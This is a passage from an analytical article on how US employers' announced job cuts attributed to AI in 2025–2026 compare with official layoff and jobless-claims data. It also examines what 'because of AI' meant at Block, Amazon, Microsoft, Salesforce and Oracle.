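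Insurers' 5,711 cuts were the most Challenger had recorded for them in one month. Blumenfeld noted that the previous record was 5,459 in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Consumer products companies had their highest monthly total since at least 2012.

Procter & Gamble and Allstate could account for most of this change, so it is too early to conclude that AI layoffs have spread across the economy. Consumer products also had the most cuts of any industry in August, with 10,057, mainly because of announcements by Procter & Gamble and the cosmetics company Estée Lauder. But Challenger attributed only 3,462 cuts to AI across all industries that month, so it must have listed at least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts under other reasons. Three months later, the industry became the main source of AI-attributed cuts.

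### The 21% share and the fall in other cuts

The 21% that RIA Novosti reported would have been much lower if employers had announced as many cuts as in the year before. They announced 573,195 cuts from January to September 2026, 39% fewer than the 946,426 that Li Dan reported for the same months of 2025.

In those nine months of 2025, AI accounted for 17,375 of the 946,426 cuts, or 1.8%. The rise in AI-attributed cuts to 120,136 would alone have raised the share to 12.7%, while the fall in total cuts to 573,195 would alone have raised it to 3%. The increase in AI-attributed cuts therefore explains most of the rise to 21%, but the fall in the total also contributed considerably.

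That fall had little to do with AI. Figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas for January to August show that about three quarters of it came from government, where announced cuts dropped from 295,273 to 22,229. Retailers' cuts fell by 84%, from 83,656 to 13,369.

Excluding government job cuts, the total for those eight months fell by only 15%, from 597,089 to 507,685. Assuming no government employer cited AI, AI's share of the remaining cuts rose from 1.7% to 22.9%. So the steep rise in 2026 doesn't depend on the unusual federal cuts in 2025.

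The federal cuts matter more for the comparison with 2025 as a whole. Besides the 293,753 cuts under "DOGE Actions", Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026) listed 20,976 under "DOGE Downstream Impact", for private employers and non-profits that had lost federal funding. Leaving these out changes AI's share as follows:

| Announced cuts included for 2025 | Total | AI's share |
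|---|---|---|
| All | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| Without DOGE Actions | 912,621 | 6.0% |
| Without DOGE Actions and DOGE Downstream Impact | 891,645 | 6.1% |

The knock-on cuts barely affect the result. The fairest 2025 figure to compare with the 21% in 2026, when there were few federal cuts, is 6.1%. By that measure, AI's share rose to about three and a half times its 2025 level. With the unadjusted 4.5%, it seems to have risen to more than four and a half times.

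AI's share of job cuts and the number of cuts attributed to AI can also move in opposite directions when total cuts change. From June to July 2026, AI-attributed cuts fell from 14,029 to 10,970, but AI's share of the month's cuts rose from 31% to 33% because cuts for other reasons fell by a larger proportion. The year-to-date share reached 24% in July, had slipped to 21% by the time RIA Novosti reported it, and fell just below 20% in October before the November announcements brought it back to 21%.

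## How announced cuts differ from jobs lost

Some announced cuts are very close to actual job losses. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream notified state authorities that it would lay off 1,095 workers in Bakersfield, California, and 448 in Tulare on 19 December 2026, and 803 in Laurel, Maryland, the next day. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, took those numbers from WARN notices, which give a place, a headcount and a date. Procter & Gamble's plan of November 2026 gives only a percentage range and a final year. Challenger counts both kinds of plan in the same total.

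News reports often count all the announced cuts as jobs already lost. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), reprinted from The Hill, said US employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November. That number probably includes more than 10,000 jobs that Procter & Gamble has until 2030 to eliminate.

### Where an announced cut can end

An announced cut becomes a US layoff only if somebody holds the job, the job is in the United States, the employer goes through with the plan and the worker doesn't leave first. The official measure of layoffs comes from JOLTS, a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey that asks about 21,000 workplaces how many people they hired and how many left. It covers businesses and government offices in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The BLS sorts departures into quits, layoffs and discharges, and "other separations", which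 are mostly retirements and transfers.

The definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) let readers work out where each ending would appear. They don't mention buyouts, so the buyout entry is based on the general rule that a voluntary departure is a quit unless the person retires or transfers.

| What happens to the announced cut | What JOLTS records |
|---|---|
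| The employer lays the worker off | Layoff or discharge |
| The worker takes a buyout | Quit, or other separation if the worker retires |
| The worker finds another job and the employer doesn't fill the post | Quit |
| The worker retires and the employer doesn't fill the post | Other separation |
| The worker moves to another of the company's US sites | Other separation at the old site, hire at the new one |
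| The worker moves to another job at the same site | Nothing |
| The post was already empty | Nothing |
| The job is abroad | Nothing |
| The employer ends a contractor's assignment | Nothing, unless the contractor's own employer lets the worker go |
| The employer cancels the plan | Nothing |
| The employer lays the worker off and later rehires them | Layoff or discharge, then hire |

Challenger's total doesn't separate these outcomes. In its note on the May figures, CME Group (2026) advises caution because the count mixes short-term plans with long-term ones, and layoffs with attrition, in which an employer shrinks by not replacing people who leave.

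The federal job cuts of 2025 are a useful test because they were large enough to show up in the official figures. Challenger attributed 293,753 announced cuts that year to DOGE. JOLTS recorded only 100,000 federal layoffs and discharges, 26,000 more than in 2024. Other separations from the federal government rose much more, from 130,000 to 244,000. The two increases total 140,000, less than half the announced number. Some of the remaining cuts fell on contractors, whom JOLTS counts under private employers, and some people will have quit. Even allowing for that, the announced figure was far higher than the number of federal employees laid off.

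Employers also reverse some of the cuts they announce. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant and offered the workers their jobs back. Challenger's tally never included these jobs because they were in Australia. If an American employer reversed its cuts, they would stay in the AI total, because Challenger doesn't revise past months.

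### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

On 19 November 2026 Luc Reynaert, Procter & Gamble's chief product supply officer, told investors that the 20% to 30% reduction would come as the company automated more of its manufacturing and logistics. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026), a Dow Jones story, reported that the target covers contractors and that the company expects $1.8 billion in annual savings by the end of the decade, partly from the job cuts.

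*P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Procter & Gamble hasn't said which plants, countries or kinds of job it will cut, or how it will count the contractors. Sellers roughly estimates the plan's size at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs, based on the company's annual report, which lists about 104,000 employees, 49% of them in manufacturing.

According to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), an earlier company filing put the number of employees in the affected areas at 52,000 across 35 countries, which is a better base for the calculation. On that base, the plan amounts to between 10,400 and 15,600 jobs, plus contractors. The 5,200-job difference between those figures is larger than the total cuts Challenger attributed to AI in either August or September 2026.

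The 15,790 cuts that Blumenfeld reported for Ohio in November give some idea of which number Challenger chose. If Challenger assigned the whole plan to the headquarters state, all other Ohio employers together announced 190 cuts if it used the top of the range, or 5,390 if it used the bottom. The entire state had 1,380 a year earlier, so a number in the upper half of the range seems most likely, but state totals vary so much from month to month that this is only a guess.

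The midpoint of Procter & Gamble's range is 13,000 jobs. Challenger would have counted all of them in November 2026, when they would have made up 17% of the month's announced cuts and, if Challenger listed them under AI, 62% of the AI figure. If Procter & Gamble spreads the cuts evenly over four years, it will eliminate about 270 jobs a month worldwide. Only the American cuts that end in a layoff will appear as layoffs in US statistics.

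Procter & Gamble may not need many layoffs to make its cuts. About 2.3% of US manufacturing workers left their jobs for any reason in January 2026. Layoffs and discharges in manufacturing averaged 0.9% a month in 2025, so roughly 1.4% of workers leave each month because they quit, retire, transfer or die. A manufacturer that lost people at that rate and replaced none of them would be 20% smaller after 16 months. Procter & Gamble has given itself about four years, which allows for turnover that could well be lower than average and for vacancies it has to fill, such as electricians' jobs at its plants.

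The company is also still carrying out a plan it announced in June 2025 to cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs over two years, so the two plans overlap until about the middle of 2027. Challenger's monthly totals would show two separate jumps, in June 2025 and November 2026, but people will have been leaving under one plan or the other throughout.

Rising costs make the outcome even less certain. According to Sellers, Procter & Gamble expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax in its 2027 financial year. Brian Jacobsen, chief economic strategist at Annex Wealth Management, questioned how much of the company's planned $10 billion in savings would come from new efficiency and how much would just offset energy and freight costs. The company could reach its target with fewer robots and more ordinary cost-cutting than it now expects, or it could miss the target.

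### What weekly jobless claims count

JOLTS figures appear about a month after the period they cover. Weekly jobless claims come out much sooner. They count people who applied for unemployment benefits in the previous week, and economists use them as a stand-in for layoffs.

Unemployment claims run at about 200,000 a week, or some 870,000 a month, which is roughly half the number of layoffs and discharges that JOLTS counts. JOLTS includes people fired for misconduct, seasonal workers whose season has ended and people laid off for little more than a week. Many of these people don't qualify for benefits or don't apply. Others go straight into a new job.

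Challenger's report counts job cuts that employers say they plan to make, whereas jobless claims come from people who are already out of work. CME Group is therefore wrong to describe the report as "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report" with more detail on industries and states. Procter & Gamble's plan, for example, added thousands of cuts to Challenger's November total but could hardly have produced any claims by the end of that month.

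### One layoff in 400

US employers lay off or discharge about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The total for January to September 2026 was 15.57 million. The January and February figures come from YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), and the March figure comes from Khaleej Times' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026). The figures for May to September come from FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), a series the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from JOLTS, and the April figure comes from an earlier FRED update. The table compares these figures with Challenger's counts.

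| Period | Layoffs and discharges | All announced cuts, as a share of these | AI-attributed cuts, as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19.85 million | 3.6% | 0.02% |
| 2024 | 20.01 million | 3.8% | 0.06% |
| 2025 | 21.24 million | 5.7% | 0.26% |
| January–September 2026 | 15.57 million | 3.7% | 0.77% |
| Total | 76.67 million | 4.3% | 0.25% |

The 191,961 AI-attributed cuts in the Russian headlines are equal to a quarter of 1% of the layoffs and discharges over the same 45 months. In May 2026, the peak month, they were equal to 2.2% of that month's total. These percentages compare the sizes of the two counts and don't measure the share of layoffs caused by AI.

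The official figures aren't precise enough to detect a number this small. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of August layoffs and discharges by 127,000 (*Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary*, 2026). That revision was larger than all the cuts Challenger had attributed to AI in the first nine months of the year.

### Why the 21% share doesn't carry over

AI's 21% share is a share of announced cuts, but Vesti in effect applied it to all layoffs. For January to September 2026, that would mean about 3.3 million Americans had lost their jobs to AI, 27 times the number of cuts Challenger listed.

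AI's share of announced cuts can't be applied to all layoffs because announced cuts aren't a representative sample. Large companies with shareholders and press offices announce cuts, but a restaurant that lets two cooks go or a builder that dismisses a crew after a job usually doesn't, so Challenger doesn't hear about those layoffs.

Announced cuts and actual layoffs are spread differently across industries. Leisure and hospitality accounted for 14.5% of layoffs and discharges in 2025, and construction for nearly 10%. In Challenger's tally, the category that covers bars, restaurants, hotels and amusement venues made up only 3% of announced cuts through November 2026. Technology companies made up 29% of announced cuts through September, while the official "information" sector, which includes software publishers, telecoms, film and broadcasting, had about 2% of layoffs in 2025. The technology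 comparison is looser than the restaurant one because the BLS puts some companies that Challenger would call technology, such as computer manufacturers, in other sectors.

So Challenger's sample overrepresents the industry that cites AI most. The AI share of all layoffs is very probably well below 21%, but it can't be calculated from announcements because nobody knows how often AI was a reason for layoffs at the employers who stayed silent.

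### Few layoffs while the AI count rose

In the official JOLTS data, layoffs averaged 1.73 million a month through September 2026, about 2% below the 2025 average. Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, put October layoffs at 1.567 million. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that finance and professional services, fields often considered vulnerable to AI, led the rise in job openings that month.

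Jobless claims have been even lower by historical standards. They were 197,000 in late September, near the lowest since 1969. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported that they hadn't exceeded 230,000 in any week of the year. In the last week of November they fell to 181,000, the fewest since May 1969. Thomas Simons, chief US economist at the financial firm Jefferies, called that figure "difficult to trust" because seasonal adjustment is hard around Thanksgiving. The steadier four-week average was 194,000.

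That average peaked at 250,750 in June 2023, according to the chart in *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026). Challenger had added its AI category weeks earlier. Since then, the running total of AI-attributed cuts has grown from 3,900 to more than 214,000, while average claims have fallen by 23%. Brown adds that the labour force is much larger now than in 1969, so the same number of claims represents a smaller share of workers.

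The AI cuts could have happened without noticeably changing the number of unemployment claims. If each of the 120,136 cuts from January to September 2026 had led an American worker to claim benefits, they would have added about 3,100 claims a week over those 39 weeks, or 1.5% of the usual number. By comparison, claims fell by 8,000 in the last week of November alone. Steady claims do rule out a wave of AI layoffs large enough to raise the national total noticeably, unless layoffs for other reasons fell by about as much at the same time.

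Layoffs can still be unusually high in a single industry. YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026) shows that employers in the information sector laid off or discharged 2.5% of their workers in January 2026 and 2.0% in February. The rate was 1.1% in February 2025, and its long-term average is 1.18%. January's rate amounts to roughly 70,000 people.

One would expect this kind of increase if AI were replacing software developers and other media and technology workers, but the timing doesn't match Challenger's AI count. Challenger attributed only about 12,000 cuts to AI in January and February combined, and its highest monthly AI counts came later in the spring. Estimates for small sectors also fluctuate a lot. But the sector's layoffs had already risen by 13% in 2025, from 395,000 to 447,000, so the increase was probably real, whether or not AI caused it.

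### How well announcements predict layoffs

Announced cuts and layoffs barely move together from year to year. If announced cuts reliably turned into layoffs, the two should rise and fall together, perhaps with a delay. In 2025, announced cuts rose by 58%, while layoffs and discharges rose by 6%. In the first nine months of 2026, announced cuts were 39% lower than a year earlier, while layoffs hardly changed. Much of both swings in announced cuts came from a single campaign of federal cuts, which had little effect on the national number of layoffs.

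Legally required layoff notices, known as WARN notices, are a better guide to job loss than announced cuts. Pawel Krolikowski and Kurt Lunsford, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tested them in *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (2020). They collected notices filed by individual workplaces since 1990, added up the number of affected workers by state and month, and checked whether a rise in that number came before a rise in job loss.

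When more workers in a state received layoff notices, new claims for unemployment benefits and the unemployment rate tended to rise there over the following months, and private employment tended to weaken. The link was strongest one and two months ahead, which fits a law that requires about two months' warning. Krolikowski and Lunsford also combined the state data into a national indicator and found that it substantially improved forecasts of manufacturing employment.

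Their result supports announcements like Dreyer's, in which an employer names the site and the date. It provides little evidence about plans like Procter & Gamble's, which specify neither. Challenger counts both kinds but doesn't publish the proportions. Predicting whether job losses will rise or fall is also easier than establishing how many jobs were lost, which is what the headlines claim to report. A series of announced layoffs can give good warning of a downturn even if a fair number of them never take place, as long as that number stays about the same. Treating 191,961 announced cuts as 191,961 lost jobs is accurate only if nearly all of them take place.

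### Finding another job

Even a completed layoff doesn't necessarily reduce total employment or keep the person out of work. JOLTS recorded 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025, and 62.8 million departures of all kinds, but employers also made 63.0 million hires. Employment grew by an average of 9,700 jobs a month that year, and by 86,000 a month so far in 2026, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Economists distinguish gross job loss, which counts layoffs, from the net change in total employment, and the Russian headlines gave a gross figure.

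If a bank lays off a programmer in March and an insurer hires them in May, that adds one layoff and one hire to the JOLTS totals. JOLTS surveys workplaces and doesn't follow individuals, so it can't show how long the programmer was out of work or whether the new job paid as well.

The BLS surveys workers about job loss every two years. Its January 2024 survey covered 2.6 million people who had lost a job between 2021 and 2023 after holding it for at least three years, because their workplace had closed or moved, there wasn't enough work, or their employer had abolished the position. About two thirds of them were working again. That share doesn't measure how quickly people find work, because some had lost their jobs three years before the interview and others only weeks before.

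People who lost jobs in 2026 may have had more trouble finding new ones than those in the 2024 BLS survey, because employers were hiring cautiously even as they kept layoffs low. The survey also came before nearly all the AI-attributed cuts. Someone who loses a job because software can now do the work may have to change occupation, which usually takes longer than moving to a competitor. An experienced engineer from a large technology company, however, may have offers within weeks. Neither JOLTS nor the 2024 survey recorded whether AI contributed to a job loss, so they can't show which case is more common.

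## Why employers name AI, and what "because of AI" can mean

The main evidence of AI's role in a particular job cut is usually the employer's own explanation. These explanations are hard to combine into a single count, since an employer that says it cut jobs "because of AI" can mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings

In the simplest case, AI already does the work. For example, a company's software answers most customer questions, so the company needs fewer support staff. Other employers cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon, though it can't yet. Some cut jobs to pay for AI chips, data centres and specialist engineers, and the people who leave may have done work that no AI can do. Others had already decided to cut jobs for another reason, such as weak sales or past overhiring, and mention AI because it sounds better. Critics call this AI washing.

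Whether AI caused a cut depends on what the employer would have done without it.

| What "because of AI" means | AI caused the cut if, without AI, the employer would have... | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the work | needed people to keep doing it | The same work gets done without new contractors or longer hours |
| AI will soon do the work | kept the staff for now | Managers can name the tasks, and rehire if the software falls short |
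| Payroll money goes to AI | spent the money on those jobs | AI spending rises while payroll falls, and the company wouldn't pay for both |
| AI is a label | (AI didn't cause it: the employer would have made the same cuts) | The plan, or the problem behind it, is older than the AI tools |

The Russian headlines probably make most readers think of software taking over people's tasks. Employers also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do or what they plan to spend on it, but those cuts are poor evidence of what AI can do. The expectations can also be wrong, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to offer 45 people their jobs back after its forecast failed.

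Large layoffs often have several causes. Without AI, an employer might have cut half as many jobs, or the same number a year later. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many of a company's job cuts AI caused than whether it caused them.

### Block

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, blamed AI for its job cuts more openly than almost any other large employer. On 26 February 2026 it said it would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In a shareholder letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" and that Block was already seeing this internally. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

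Challenger's AI total for February was 4,680. If that total includes Block's 4,000 or so cuts, they made up at least 85% of it.

In the filing's section on the cost of the cuts, Block described their purpose without mentioning AI, saying the plan would "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". Lawyers write this kind of sentence for almost any restructuring, so it isn't good evidence of a hidden motive. But someone classifying the cuts from that page alone would have put them under "Restructuring".

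Block also had reasons to cut jobs that had nothing to do with new tools. It grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and its share price had fallen 40% since early 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation’* (Small, 2026). In November 2023, Block capped its workforce at 12,000. Dorsey has admitted that the company over-hired during the pandemic and that he built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, a mistake he corrected only in 2024. The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* uses this history to argue that Dorsey was at least partly AI washing.

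Block had already started a smaller round of cuts, which Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* less than three weeks before the big announcement. Ten per cent of Block's staff was about 1,000 people. If Block would have cut only those jobs without AI, then AI accounts for the other 3,000 or so. That is a rough guess, since the smaller round may have been an early sign of the larger one, and Block might have made further cuts later in the year anyway.

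Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, rejected the over-hiring explanation in an interview with Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. She pointed to gross profit per employee:

| Year | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | About $500,000 |
| 2022 | 12,430 | About $500,000 |
| 2024 | Under 12,000 | About $750,000 |
| 2025 | Over 10,000 | About $1 million |
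| 2026 (target) | Just under 6,000 | About $2 million |

Ahuja has a point about the years up to 2022, when Block's gross profit grew as fast as its workforce. By 2025, gross profit per employee was twice its pre-pandemic level. A sceptic could reply that a software company should need fewer people per dollar as it grows, so flat gross profit per employee in the years up to 2022 was a sign of waste.

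The 2026 target adds little to her argument. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18% that year, which would have raised gross profit per employee to about $1.2 million without any job cuts. The rest of the increase comes from dividing by fewer employees, whatever the reason for the cuts.

Her evidence on productivity is more useful. She said each engineer's productivity had risen 40% since September 2025, and that Block had built a risk model in a fraction of the quarter it used to take. With a 40% gain, a company can do the same engineering work with 29% fewer engineers. Block cut over 40% of its whole workforce, so unless other departments had gained even more, the gains AI had already produced can't explain all the cuts. The rest must have reflected a bet on better tools, overdue trimming, or a willingness to drop some work.

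Dorsey's later comments are consistent with that bet. In a Wired interview quoted by Gizmodo, he called the layoffs "proactive" and said AI coding tools had become much better in December at handling large code bases. Fortune (2026) reported that he had worked out the "minimal number of people" needed to run the company.

The tools did improve after the cuts. In Block's *Q1 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Dorsey wrote that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live software in mid-April as in January. Builderbot, an AI system, made 15% of those changes with a person only approving the release. Faults after a change fell by over 70% from a year earlier.

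Layoffs alone can raise output per engineer if the people who leave were producing less than those who stay. But if Block cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, output per remaining engineer would have risen by a factor of only about 1.7, even if those who left had written no code. The rest of the increase must have come from something else, and AI is the obvious candidate. However, AI tools may split work into more and smaller changes, which would raise the number of changes without getting more done.

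Block's finances since then don't settle the matter. Gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter while spending on product development fell 11%, according to the Taiwanese news report *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (商傳媒, 2026), which took this to mean that AI and automation were making up for the lost staff. But gross profit had grown slightly faster, by 24%, in the last quarter before the cuts. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) credited the latest rise to Cash App and steady consumer spending. Cash App has been lending much more, and Block's losses on loans and transactions rose 66% to $602 million.

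The results show that Block could lose two fifths of its staff without obvious damage in the first seven months. Either capable AI or thousands of unneeded employees would explain that. Given the jump in code changes, AI was probably doing a real share of the work by spring, but Block decided on the cuts before most of that jump.

### Amazon

Amazon's explanations changed in the opposite direction. In a June 2025 memo quoted by Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected the corporate workforce to shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". He didn't tie this forecast to any particular cuts.

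When Amazon announced 14,000 cuts that October, Beth Galetti's memo to staff cited AI mainly as a reason to move faster. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Lays Off 14,000 Corporate Staff* quotes her as writing that AI was "enabling companies to innovate much faster than ever before", and that Amazon needed fewer layers to keep up. She didn't say AI would do the work of the people leaving. In a passage Quartz reproduced, she also wrote of "shifting resources" to Amazon's "biggest bets", which is closer to moving money than to automation.

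Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He said they weren't really about money either. "It's culture," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*). Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) includes his explanation that years of fast growth had left Amazon with more people and more layers of management.

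Amazon's memos give his account decent support. In the October memo, Amazon traced the effort to a note about culture and removing layers that Jassy had posted the year before. In the January memo about the next 16,000 cuts (Amazon, 2026), Galetti again blamed layers and bureaucracy and didn't mention AI. She described the second round as work that some teams hadn't finished in October.

The growth in Amazon's total workforce doesn't show whether the company over-hired in its offices, where it made the cuts. Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts* gives 798,000 employees in 2019 and 1.5 million in June 2025, but only about 350,000 of the 1.5 million work in corporate jobs. The two rounds of cuts together came to almost 9% of the corporate staff.

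Jassy also had reasons to play down AI. The October cuts had already raised fears about AI taking jobs, and he needed the remaining staff to use AI tools. His claim that money had little to do with the cuts is hard to reconcile with Amazon's spending. Fortune described Amazon as cutting costs wherever it could to pay for AI data centres, and CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia’* quotes Jassy as saying that Amazon's cloud business had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by 2027.

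On the available evidence, most of the October cuts would probably have happened without AI tools, though the need to pay for data centres may have made them larger. Challenger's tables suggest that it counted them under AI anyway. If so, this differs from ordinary AI washing, because the label came mostly from Challenger's reading of a memo.

### Moving the money

Microsoft is a clearer example of jobs disappearing while AI spending rises. According to *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), the company cut 6,000 jobs in May 2025 and 9,000 in July, in a year when it was spending $80 billion on AI infrastructure. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was writing 20% to 30% of the company's code.

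Neither fact shows why the 15,000 jobs went. Programmers do a lot besides writing code, so a company whose AI writes a quarter of its code can't necessarily do without a quarter of its programmers. The job cuts also couldn't have paid for the data centres. Even if each job had cost Microsoft $300,000 a year, cutting all 15,000 would have saved $4.5 billion a year, less than 6% of the $80 billion. At most, the savings offset a little of the spending's effect on profits, and investors may have wanted to see that.

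Challenger can't have put Microsoft's May cuts under AI, because it recorded only 75 AI-attributed cuts in the first half of 2025. In July the AI total jumped to 10,300, and an entry of 9,000 from Microsoft would fit both that figure and the 13,037 cuts at technology companies. If Challenger did record those 9,000 cuts under AI, it listed two rounds of Microsoft layoffs, two months apart, under different reasons.

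Some companies say openly that they are cutting jobs to fund investment in AI. The Irish Times, in an article from the Financial Times, quotes the software maker Atlassian as saying that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI". Autodesk gave a similar reason for about 1,000 cuts, mostly in sales. In such cases, people may have lost their jobs because of AI without it taking over any of their tasks.

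Speaking of the tally as a whole, Andy Challenger argues that even where AI isn't replacing the roles, the money for them is going to AI. That is a fair reason to record the cuts under AI, but it means the category includes lost jobs that AI didn't replace.

Oracle, the database and cloud company, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of increased investment in AI, according to The Irish Times. But a former Oracle strategist said managers had pressured staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would replace them. Both accounts could be true, either of different jobs or of the same job.

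Oracle's 21,000 job cuts could also help explain the monthly AI totals. Setting aside October 2025 for Amazon, only April and May had AI totals large enough to include a new entry of that size in the months up to September 2026. Challenger may have recorded the cuts in stages or under another reason, but if it entered them all at once under AI, they made up most of the AI total for one of those two months.

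AI can also lead to job cuts indirectly through its effect on share prices. Many of the software companies that cut jobs in 2026 had just seen their share prices fall because investors thought AI would hurt their business. Such a company may cut staff partly because of AI even if it has never bought any, and its reason doesn't fit neatly into any of the four meanings.

### Customer service at Salesforce

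The claim that AI already does the work is most plausible in customer service, because a company can count how many questions its software resolves without a person. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that boards were ordering managers to "automate vast swathes" of these jobs. She said companies tend to see customer service as a cost and employ many people to do it. She gave the example of Salesforce, the business software company, which cut 4,000 support positions in September 2025.

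Challenger's AI figure of 7,000 for that month is large enough to include those 4,000 cuts. They would count as replacement in the strict sense if customers kept getting the same help and Salesforce didn't move the work to contractors or other departments. Salesforce also sells AI tools to businesses, so it has a commercial reason to present its own support desk as proof that they work. Its claim could still be true, but it needs figures on resolved cases and repeat calls to support it.

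### The case for AI washing

In *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (7 January 2026), the research firm Oxford Economics made the best-known general argument that employers exaggerate AI's role. It accepted that AI was probably eliminating some jobs but doubted that companies were replacing workers with it on a significant scale.

*AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics thought blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring. Ben May, the firm's director of global macro research, told NewsNation that some companies were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". The firm also noted that employers blamed market and economic conditions for 245,000 cuts in 2025, over four times as many as they attributed to AI.

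Oxford Economics also tested whether AI was replacing workers at scale. If it were, the same output would need fewer people, so output per worker should be growing faster. The firm found that it generally wasn't.

This is evidence against claims of mass replacement, but it is a weak test of Challenger's count. US employers have roughly 160 million people on their payrolls. Even if AI had taken over all the work behind the 191,961 cuts, output per worker would have risen by only about 0.12% over more than three years, which is far too small to see in productivity figures. The firm also warned that things could change quickly if AI kept improving and many companies adopted it. Its analysis came before about two thirds of the AI-attributed cuts.

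Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that job cuts are blamed on AI in headlines, but the companies usually say only that they expect AI to cover the work. "They're just hoping," he said, and they say it because they think investors want to hear it. A company that sincerely expects AI to do the work is making a forecast, perhaps a bad one. Citing AI is AI washing only if the company would have cut the jobs anyway.

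Investors don't reliably reward such announcements. Block's shares rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026), and Cisco's also rose. But the Financial Times looked at a year of job cuts that companies had linked to AI and found that share prices rose the next day in fewer than half the cases. Over the next 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index.

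That weakens the idea that AI washing persists because investors reward it, but it doesn't prove that naming AI hurts a share price. Many of the companies were software makers whose shares were already falling, and a fair comparison would need similar companies that cut jobs without mentioning AI. Managers may also have wanted investor approval, hoping for Block's result and getting something worse. Cappelli described an older version of AI washing, in which companies announced layoffs they never carried out and their share prices rose until investors noticed.

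The argument carries more weight because technology companies hired very fast during the pandemic, when demand was high and borrowing was cheap, and many have been shrinking since. Higher interest rates from 2022 onwards also made it more expensive to fund projects that would take years to earn money, though Dorsey and Jassy both talked about past hiring, not borrowing costs. In its report on 2025, Challenger attributed the job losses in technology to a combination of over-hiring and AI. That fits with the similar number of cuts the industry announced in 2023, before it was blaming AI.

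Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that she still saw no mass replacement of workers in the data. The same article suggests checking whether an employer can name the work its AI plan will change. If it can't, the plan looks a lot like plain cost-cutting. Salesforce could name the work, and Block could do so for its engineers, but Amazon didn't try to.

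### Reasons to leave AI out

Employers also have reasons to hide AI's role. Andy Challenger said in Blumenfeld's July report that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". Companies need their remaining staff to adopt AI tools, and people who think they are training their replacement, like the former Oracle strategist, have little reason to help.

Quartz cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which the share of employees worried about losing their job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%. The Montefiore dispute shows that a union can use an employer's mention of AI against it, and disclosure laws may make companies' lawyers more cautious.

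These incentives make a company's silence about AI hard to interpret. ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 despite strong results. Its chief financial officer talked about removing layers and letting engineers get on with their work. A critic of AI washing praised this in Quartz as rare honesty. It may well have been, but a company hiding AI's role would have said much the same thing.

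MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared* reports that Oxford Economics thought the AI figures were more likely to be too high than too low. That view was reasonable for 2025, when the largest cut attributed to AI was probably Amazon's, but it is less secure for 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, became much more capable during the year, and by April one was making about a seventh of Block's software changes. Sceptics who argued in January that companies were cutting jobs only in the hope that AI could do the work may have been right at the time, but their argument may not apply to the companies that made cuts later.

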